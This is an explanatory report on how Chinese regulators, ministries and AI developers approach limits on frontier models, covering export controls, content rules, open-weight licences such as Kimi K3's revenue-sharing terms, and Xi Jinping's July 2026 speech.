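# How Chinese AI developers and policymakers differ over restricting frontier AI models

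## What can be restricted, and who in China has a say?

Chinese companies train some of the world's most capable AI models and release many of them free for anyone to download. In 2026 the Chinese government began to reconsider how freely companies should share such models. In July Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. In October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In December DeepSeek, the best known Chinese developer, announced extra checks on its strongest models before release.

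People in China's companies, ministries, security services and universities disagree about these measures, and their views can't be ranked simply from permissive to strict. An official may want strict rules on what a chatbot tells the Chinese public but no limit on how powerful the next model becomes.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, essentially a very large file of numbers, to improve its outputs. The finished weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing.

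Developers decide who gets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their options as a spectrum. At one end, a company keeps its model entirely to itself. Further along, it sells API access, which lets customers send requests to its servers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way. All of these are closed models. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, users download the weights and run them on their own machines. Chinese sources usually call this "open source", although most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

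After release, a developer has much more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights can be downloaded. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer has none of them over downloaded copies. Taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have, and they can pass those copies on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, observes that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Each holder of the weights also decides whether to install a fix.

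When a company publishes a model's weights, it also loses the ability to filter requests and answers for copies run elsewhere, because its filters run on its own servers. DeepSeek therefore tests every model without these filters before publishing it, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The properties that worry regulators are hard to separate from the ones users want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinguishing features of open-weight models. Three attract users: wider access, easier customisation, and the ability to run the model locally. The other two are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use. Hardware costs also put a practical limit on misuse. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the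 most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Four kinds of restriction

A development limit, such as a pause or a ceiling on the computation that goes into one model, restricts how fast or how far developers train models. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, argued for slowing development and for tighter controls on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), an article written with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

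A release limit restricts making a model's weights public. A state can impose one, or a company can impose one on itself. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, under DeepSeek's December policy, a model the company has cleared for its online service needs separate approval before its weights can be released.

A foreign-access limit restricts passing a model, or the means to build it, to users or owners outside China. The October proposal, Announcement No. 48, is one such limit. Companies must register before exporting a listed technology, and the list includes large models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

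Content controls restrict what AI services in China may say to the public. According to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, general internet rules already forbid ten categories of content, including leaking state secrets and subverting state power. Before launching an AI service, a developer must also file its model with the internet regulator and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, to check that the model's answers are acceptable. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) counts 31 risks that developers must guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

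A hypothetical company in Hangzhou illustrates how little these overlap. It has one new model, its strongest so far, and wants to train a larger successor, post the new model's weights for download, sell API access to foreign customers, install the model in a data centre in Malaysia, and launch a chatbot in China.

| | Train a successor | Publish the weights | Sell API access abroad | Install it in Malaysia | Launch a chatbot in China |
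|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development limit | Stopped or slowed | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Release limit | Free | Stopped | Free | Free, under a private contract | Free |
| Foreign-access limit, as proposed in October 2026 | Free | Registration first; no export of some models | Free | Registration first; no export of some models | Free |
| Content control | Free | Free | Free | Free | Filing and testing first |

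The free API access in the third row comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays the account's explanation that foreigners may keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, even when the service runs on a model subject to the controls. According to the account, Beijing wants oversight when the technology itself is transferred or runs on servers overseas. Other limits on foreign access could be stricter.

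In practice, the rows overlap somewhat. A student in Wuhan and a competitor in California can download a model from the same public page, so an export rule can end up restricting open release even if its drafters don't object to openness at home. Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had obtained both "open-source and overseas licensing rights" by registering. Content control also affects users abroad. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into the weights, so a foreign user who downloads one gets some of the censorship with it.

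Once the four are separate, positions that sound contradictory often aren't. DeepSeek says that it remains committed to open weights, and it has also adopted a release limit for its most capable models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September 2026 that warned at length about AI and called for stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information. He did not ask anyone to slow development, as SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out. (SCSP is the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation.)

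The choice of restriction also depends on which danger a person has in mind. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publication worsens the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, so they leave it off their list of risks that publication increases. Someone who agrees, and who fears loss of control most, has reason to want a development limit but little reason to oppose downloads. DeepSeek is more cautious, and before publishing weights it tests for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation.

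### Who decides

Real political power lies with the Communist Party, which exercises it through commissions above the ministries and Party committees inside them. The leadership sets the direction and gives approval, while ministries and agencies write almost all AI regulations. This account comes from Sheehan's guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which is also the main source for the following sketch.

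The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct legal power over developers. It leads the drafting and enforcement of the binding rules on AI, and it set up the systems that require companies to register models and have them tested before deployment. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service, responsible for espionage abroad and political security at home. In AI policy, it takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the technology export rules and issued the October proposal with the science ministry.

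The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and leads the "AI+" programme, which aims to spread AI across the economy. It apparently also coordinates AI policy across the ministries, though the leadership has never made that role public and Sheehan is unsure how well it works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work for them. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises the leadership on long-term scientific strategy and funds major projects. Its role in domestic AI regulation is now largely indirect.

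These bodies regularly make rules together, though outsiders often sort them into a camp for control and a camp for speed. The CAC, NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats the order of signatures on a major regulation as one sign of who has influence. On the 2023 rules for generative AI, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

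Nobody on Sheehan's list has the specific job of limiting how far companies may train their models, and nobody has sole charge of open releases. This doesn't mean Beijing lacks the means to restrict either.

 

The government certainly could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means", in Webster's words. Some of the other means are direct. Singer and Sheehan cite 2025 reports that authorities in Zhejiang province were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its employees had surrendered their passports.

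The main developers this applies to are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to associate "AI safety" with accidents and unintended model behavior, and "security" with enemies. Chinese policy documents use *anquan* for both, and the word also appears in the term for state security. *Security*, Hellström's dictionary entry for the China Media Project, defines state security as consolidating the Party's rule and protecting it from domestic and foreign threats.

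Official translations switch between "safety" and "security", and "not always in a super logical way", Sheehan (2026) writes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*. Independent translators differ as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the title of the technical standard for generative AI services as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, while Singer and Sheehan call an earlier draft "Basic Security Requirements". Someone who knew only CSET's title might expect tests for dangerous capabilities, but much of the standard concerns political content.

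This ambiguity has led to a dispute over what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, a group of them signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "safety and security". Scott Singer took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project took it as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first, and noted that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the CAC's standards, which focus heavily on content. Those contributions are good evidence of what the companies must do to operate in China, but weaker evidence of everything they meant by the pledge. The regulator's concerns have since widened. Sheehan reports that bodies under the CAC now work on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and that their 2025 risk framework gives significant attention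 to loss of human control.

"Control" is similarly ambiguous. In Chinese policy documents, "controllable" AI has at various times meant AI under the state's control, AI under human control, and industrial systems that behave reliably. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst who contributed to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thought Xi's reference to loss of control in July probably did mean AI systems going wrong. She was less sure that China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. She also could not tell whether the talk of restricting foreign access to Chinese models came from such worries or from a fear of leaking know-how.

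### What outsiders can know

Accounts of what happens inside companies and ministries often rely on anonymous sources. SCSP writes that DeepSeek "reportedly" tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, based on a newspaper report that relied on an unnamed source. Sheehan warns that parts of his guide to the bureaucracy are informed speculation because turf wars are hard to see from outside.

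Because the Party controls the press, published statements are easy to attribute but hard to interpret. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the October rules, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. State media attacked Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as a "Cold War script". Zhuang reports, however, that in conversation some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response. Those conversations may well be more candid than the editorials, but readers cannot check them or judge how many people share the view.

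Authoritative texts are also open to interpretation. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some may read this as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

Companies seldom criticise policy in public. They have good reason to be discreet, since trouble with regulators, especially over politically sensitive content, can jeopardise their future business. When the CAC published a draft in April 2023 that would have required generative AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and outputs, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published objections. Baidu and other large companies "quietly lobbied" for similar changes, according to Singer and Sheehan, and the final version was softer. A developer's silence about a new restriction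 is therefore weak evidence that it agrees.

China's standards-setting body became less transparent in 2025, according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, and it is unclear how far companies racing to release new models follow its standards.

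## Why do many Chinese developers publish their weights, and why do some hold back?

Most of the leading Chinese developers publish weights because it brings them users and attention, and because they don't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants their models. When they hold back, it is mostly for financial reasons, since any cloud company can sell access to a model with public weights and keep the proceeds. In 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax tried a compromise in which anyone may download their flagship models, but large companies must make a deal with the developer before building certain businesses on them.

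### What each company publishes

Every download comes with a licence that sets the legal terms of use. DeepSeek and Z.ai use the MIT licence, a short licence originally written for ordinary software, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is longer but has much the same effect. Other developers have written their own terms. The first six rows below are based mainly on Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of licences on a Chinese business site. The last two describe releases from 2025.

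| Developer | Published weights | Licence | What the developer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | MIT | Since December 2026, its strongest models need separate approval before publication |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | No commercial conditions |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Its own | Larger companies that sell model access must sign an agreement |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | No commercial conditions |
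| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Its own | Companies with revenue above $50 million must sign an agreement to sell model access or rival work assistants |
| MiniMax | M3 | Its own | Products earning over $20 million a year need permission |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 (June 2025) | Apache 2.0 | ERNIE 5.0 launched in November 2025 as a hosted service |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Its main Doubao models were closed in 2025 |

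MiniMax has changed its licence terms fastest. It released M2.7 in April 2026 under a licence that barred all commercial use without written permission. Two months later, it let businesses use M3 freely in products earning up to $20 million a year, provided they displayed "Built with MiniMax M3" and notified the company once. Some users thanked MiniMax for listening to complaints about M2.7, according to Huxiu, though other developers still found the company's definition of commercial use vague.

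Alibaba's small 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 is free for any purpose (parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights), but the licence for its large model, Qwen3.8-Max, requires companies above a revenue threshold to get permission for two kinds of business. One is selling access to the model, and the other is offering what Alibaba calls an "AI Work Assistant", meaning a coding or office product like its own Qoder and QwenWork. A translation tool or a shopping app doesn't count. In late August Alibaba published an experimental preview of its next design, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and dropped the revenue threshold for it, so even a tiny company needs permission before entering either business.

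Huxiu presents these terms as a tightening, and they are stricter than the Apache licence. But *Kimi's tightrope*, a blog analysis of Moonshot's licence by Interconnected, points out that Alibaba had also tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its own cloud. Qwen3.8-Max is more open than that model, which nobody outside Alibaba could download.

Z.ai has loosened its licences over a longer period. It limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research, allowed businesses to use the next two if they registered, and adopted the MIT licence for its open flagship models from GLM-4.5 onwards.

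MiniMax's licence for H3, its video model, excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Ryan Lee, the company's head of developer relations, attributed the American exclusion to lawsuits in which Hollywood studios accuse MiniMax of infringing copyright. The company's official explanation for the other exclusions was that regulations in those places were still changing. Organisations there can apply for separate permission. MiniMax therefore limited foreign access to H3 for legal reasons that have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

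### Two arguments from 2024

The arguments for publishing weights and for withholding them both predate Chinese models' fame abroad. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a short-lived advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that OpenAI hadn't stopped others from catching up by keeping its models closed. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned, so the company lost little by publishing. He described open source as more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it made a company attractive to work for.

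Robin Li, who runs Baidu, argued the opposite in a speech to staff that spring. He said closed models would keep their lead because a company that charges for its model earns the money to buy computing power and hire talent. He also rejected the comparison with Linux, the open-source operating system, which improves because thousands of outsiders contribute code. People who download a model's weights don't usually send back anything the developer can use in the next version.

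DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and became world-famous within days. The following month, Baidu announced that it would open its ERNIE 4.5 models, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much publishing the best models could help adoption. Baidu released the weights on 30 June. In July, The Exchange Asia's *Chinese AI Firm Moonshot Launches Open-Source Model Kimi K2* listed Baidu among the companies that had embraced open release. The reversal was partial, since Baidu launched its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, as a hosted service.

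Li was wrong that open models would keep falling further behind. When Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, it said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall (*China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, 2026). Li's point about money has proved more accurate, and much of the new licensing is an attempt to address it.

Liang has moved towards commercial arguments too. Huxiu cites leaked notes of a meeting with investors, in which he said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover its costs in ten months and that outside hosts can't match those costs. Even with the weights, he argued, few companies would have the will and the engineers to run the model as cheaply. If that's right, DeepSeek can publish its weights and still offer the cheapest access to the model. The claim needs some caution, because the notes are a leak and Liang had an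 obvious reason to reassure investors.

### What a developer gains

Moonshot kept its original Kimi model closed. According to Interconnected, that model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there found those later models cheap and good at coding. By July 2026, K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*. The models had also improved a great deal, so openness doesn't fully explain their success, but a foreign programmer would have had much less reason to try an unknown company's closed service.

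American companies have used Chinese models to develop their own AI systems. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the AI developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model of its own.

Z.ai makes an effort to attract this kind of attention. In August 2026 Ox Alpha, a free model whose maker was not named, appeared on OpenRouter, a website that gives developers access to models from many companies. It became the most used model on the site on its first day. Six days later Z.ai revealed that the model was its own and published the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash. TMTPost's *免费的代价*, an analysis on a Chinese technology site, explains that anonymity lets testers judge the model without knowing that it is Chinese, and lets the company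 quietly withdraw a model that disappoints. Z.ai had done the same with GLM-5 in February, and its shares rose more than 38% on the day it revealed the model's identity. Investors may have been responding more to the model's quality or the publicity than to the open weights.

The evidence that openness helps with hiring is weaker. Liang said in 2024 that openness attracts people, and Webster thinks other startups learned from the attention DeepSeek received that an open release could help them attract investment and recruits. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with figures on who joined which company and why.

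Large cloud companies have another reason to publish weights. Someone who builds a product on Qwen may later rent servers from Alibaba to run it, so Alibaba can earn from the customer without charging for the model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and makes money from it through advertising and its app store. This approach is harder for Moonshot, which has no comparable cloud business.

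ByteDance's Doubao chatbot already had a mass audience in China in 2025, so the company had less need for others to host its models to reach users. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, also sells access to models that other developers have published. ByteDance can therefore profit from open weights while keeping its own best models closed. This is an inference from its position, and the company has not given it as its reason.

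### Too few chips

American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. A chip can be used to train a new model or answer users' requests, but not both at once. The more people use a Chinese startup's current model, the fewer chips the startup has left to train the next one. Webster lists this among the reasons for open release. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve users on their own hardware.

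Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 as a service that only it could provide. Within 48 hours, demand was close to the limit of its computing capacity, and on 19 July it stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones, as The Paper's *Kimi K3全面开源* reports. On 27 July it published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download. More than ten outside providers now offer the model, by TMTPost's count, and many of them bought or rented the hardware themselves. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage.

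Moonshot had promised the weights at launch, before the demand arrived, so the shortage didn't cause the release. But the shortage does show what the company would have given up by staying closed. Moonshot was turning away customers, so it couldn't have served at least some of the users who went to other hosts.

Developers don't always hoard their chips, however. During the Ox Alpha test, Z.ai served more than 500,000 users over 13 million sessions and paid for all the computing itself, according to company figures reported by TMTPost. It ran the test on Chinese-made chips, which may have been easier to get, but it evidently still thought that winning users was worth a lot of scarce computing time.

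### How much foreigners use Chinese models

The most quoted adoption figures come from OpenRouter and count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CNBC reported that Chinese models had handled over 30% of US companies' tokens on the platform in every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. The average was 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* reproduces CNBC's wording.

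The share then rose to a record 58% by the middle of July, according to Fortune (2026). Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* gives the same record but adds that the share briefly reached 63% in the first week of the month, so the two numbers are probably averages over different periods. DeepSeek was the most popular choice among American companies.

Price explains much of the appeal of open Chinese models. An analyst at OpenRouter told CNBC that they cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones, according to Quartz (2026). Eugene Cheah, who runs another platform that offers such models, compared choosing one to buying a Honda instead of a Ferrari in an interview reproduced in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). He said that as the gap between the best model and the second best shrinks, more customers ask whether the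 difference matters.

In the week ending on November 22nd, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), compared with about 7 trillion in a similar week a year earlier. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion tokens. The three American models in the top nine accounted for 19 trillion, although their volume had risen by almost 30% in a week while the Chinese total fell.

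These figures cover only OpenRouter. Yicai Global explains that they exclude everything customers buy directly from a developer, through a large cloud company or in a consumer app, as well as anything those customers run on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell heavily through the first three channels. People who choose OpenRouter are also likely to compare prices.

Spending data look very different. Ramp, an American company that tracks business expenses, found that 6.1% of the businesses paying for AI in July paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. This measure also has gaps, because it covers only Ramp's customers and misses companies that download a model and run it for free.

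Price differences help reconcile the two sets of figures. In July, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Fable cost $50. A company that got 58% of its output from DeepSeek and the rest from Fable would pay DeepSeek about two cents of every dollar it spent.

### The case for charging

Besides low prices, developers have to contend with other companies selling access to their models. If a customer runs K3 through an American host, the payment goes to the host. The host did not pay to train the model, so it can charge less than Moonshot and still make a profit. BestHub, a site for software developers, says MiniMax's strict April licence is linked to this problem, as the clouds of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had started selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. Huxiu compares the problem to one that the software companies MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp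 faced earlier. All three rewrote their licences after cloud companies began hosting their free products.

DeepSeek raised its prices instead. On 13 August it published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence and increased its peak-hour price from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million output tokens. Customers with the hardware could still run the model without paying DeepSeek, but those who wanted DeepSeek to run it would pay four and a half times as much at peak hours. Huxiu sees a weakness in this plan. An outside host would have had to be extremely efficient to undercut DeepSeek at 6 yuan but has far more room to do so at 27 yuan, so Liang's claim that nobody can match his costs matters less.

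Z.ai also raised prices, by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and its usage still grew by 400%. Its managers told investors that a good enough model gives its developer the power to set prices. Sales through its open platform and API brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about 25% in 2025, when it earned most of its money by installing models on customers' premises.

TMTPost argues that such differences in revenue explain the differences in licences. Z.ai, it says, makes money from its own API, so it doesn't mind who downloads the model as long as some of them become customers, whereas a company that depends on outside hosts has to set conditions in advance. But TMTPost reports in the same article that Moonshot gets over 70% of its revenue from its API, and Moonshot chose the restrictive licence. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either. Alibaba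 gives away its small models and protects its large ones, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's open flagships are under the MIT licence. The companies seem to disagree about whether free distribution will bring them customers.

Investors may add to the pressure for a stricter licence. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current subscriptions and usage, reached $300 million in June 2026. According to TMTPost, the company closed a funding round at the end of July and then sought a valuation of $50 billion, before new money, in the next one. That is more than 160 times the June revenue figure, so investors would need to believe that sales will grow very quickly. Moonshot has since filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). TMTPost thinks a deal with the big American cloud companies would help persuade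 the stock market that Moonshot has a lasting source of income. No investor has said publicly that they asked for a stricter licence, so their influence is an inference from the timing.

### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot's earlier licence for K2, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, but this rule did not require payment. K3's licence keeps a version of the rule and adds a financial condition.

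The new rule in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the download page that carries the licence, applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let other people use a language model and meaningfully control its inputs, settings or training data. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it or any affiliate runs such a business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

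Under Moonshot's terms, a startup that sells access to K3 and has $19 million in yearly revenue would owe Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement before selling any access to K3, because the test is its total revenue, not what it earns from the model. A bank of any size could run K3 for its own staff without an agreement. An app that uses K3 to make slides wouldn't need one either, since its customers get a finished feature and not the model itself. If the app became big enough, it would have to display the name "Kimi K3" unless it bought K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners.

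The words "any commercial purpose" go beyond a charge for reselling K3. Read literally, they would also require the cloud company to sign before building K3 into an ordinary product, even if it never sold access to the model.

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. That is true of American providers, but SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access in China, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. In China the rule therefore mainly affects the clouds of ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba (a Moonshot investor) and companies of similar size.

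The licence doesn't set a price. In August, Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) cited three people familiar with the talks, who said Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage and a deal was not certain, as China Economic Review also notes. At K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, 30% is $4.50, slightly more than the $4.40 Z.ai was charging in total for the same amount of output from GLM-5.2. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer a cheaper model under the MIT licence instead, which limits what Moonshot can ask for.

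Cloud companies willing to pay Moonshot for K3 still have to work out how much they owe. A large cloud customer often signs one yearly contract for servers, storage and several AI models, with a discount on the whole package, so someone must decide how much of the payment to attribute to K3. Moonshot will want usage records to check the figure, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. TMTPost identifies these issues as the sticking points in the talks.

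Moonshot already has some smaller deals. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed in July that it shares revenue from Kimi usage with Moonshot. Paddy Srinivasan, the head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed a commercial agreement that includes technical help and early access to the next model, so a host gets more for its money than permission to offer the model. Huxiu concludes that the licence has so far brought Moonshot more negotiations than income.

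Moonshot's revenue-sharing contracts may also make its model easier for the US government to restrict. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks an American court might treat a plain download of open weights as a transfer of information, which the government would have difficulty banning. A signed agreement to share revenue with a Chinese company is more clearly a transaction, and the US Commerce Department has a rule that lets it block transactions with "foreign adversary" companies on security grounds.

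### What the developers have said about limits

None of these companies appears to have taken a public position for or against government limits on publishing weights or on foreign access to Chinese models. Their statements are about their own plans. DeepSeek was the most direct in its December policy, where it committed to open weights but with extra approval for the strongest models.

Moonshot's leaders have spoken most warmly about openness. When Moonshot released K3's weights, it said that a broad, open ecosystem was the best place for a technology as consequential as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Yang Zhilin, its founder, has said that open source will be "the absolute winner" if open and closed models become equally capable. This is a prediction about markets, and his reasons were commercial: more partners, more uses and more ways to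 reach customers. We can infer little from it about what he would want the government to do with a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

In October, Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi and deliberately restricted its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A company can do this whether or not it publishes the weights, so it isn't a limit on release and doesn't show whether Moonshot supports such limits.

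A company's release decisions don't reliably show its views on regulation. A developer might publish all its weights because its rivals do, yet privately welcome a rule that made every company stop. Another might keep its best model closed to protect its income, but still oppose export controls that would make it lose foreign customers.

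## What have China's leaders and domestic rules said about open models?

Xi Jinping has encouraged open source in general terms but has not promised that companies may publish every model they build, however capable. The domestic rules now in force mostly apply after publication, when somebody uses a model to offer a service to the Chinese public. Legal scholars have begun to debate publication itself, and in May 2026 a group proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

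### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in 2026, and Sheehan calls Xi's speech there his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi said countries should be open and innovative, keep AI secure and controllable, learn from one another's civilisations, and build global rules together, with an important role for the United Nations.

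Xi mentioned open source once, in his remarks on openness, when he asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" before turning to upgrading traditional industries. He didn't mention weights, licences or any class of model.

He went into more detail on security, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to stay under human control at all times. He also objected to countries overstretching the idea of national security, which Sheehan reads as an implicit criticism of the United States. Three months later, MOFCOM proposed export controls of its own. Much of the rest was an offer to developing countries, including 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

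Near the end, Xi said that AI was advancing at "staggering speed" and that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically, although he had raised it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies generally. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed how prominent the risks were. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it only as a formality. Lu thinks officials saw dangerous models as a distant problem while Chinese developers lagged, and take it more seriously now that those developers are close to the frontier.

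Some of the security language may be less dramatic than it sounds in English. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI mainly concerned harmful content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. English readers may wrongly take the term to mean shutting down a rogue system.

### Did the speech settle the matter?

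Webster traces the phrase Xi used, *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放, "open source and openness"), to the government's 2017 AI development plan. The plan's drafters could not have had today's large language models in mind. They meant open-source development in a broad sense and the sharing of advances between sectors. But the *Wall Street Journal* and several commentators took Xi's line on open source as an endorsement of open models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

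Chinese state media have kept using the phrase loosely. The Strategist found that before ChatGPT they used it for things like cloud computing and data sets, and that in March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua applied it to the design of AI chips. China could therefore honour Xi's words by sharing software, data and smaller models, even if a company did not release the weights of its best models.

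Xi was already linking security to development in 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2023 regulation on generative AI turned this into an instruction that the state give the two equal weight. Xi repeated the formula in July, using the phrase *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), "equal weight to development and security", but the official English version has only "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

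An official can't tell from the formula what to do when the two conflict. Someone at MIIT could quote it to support an open release, and someone at the MSS could quote it to oppose the same release. Sheehan expects this, since people across the Chinese system use Xi's words to advance their own goals.

Sheehan read the speech as a restatement of existing policy. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had a very similar line about encouraging open source, and Sheehan had expected something stronger if the leadership were fully committed to open models, which are China's biggest selling point abroad. He was also struck that Xi began his conclusion with a proverb about wise people adapting to changing circumstances. The proverb might mean that the policy will change if the technology does, though Sheehan admits he could be reading too much into it.

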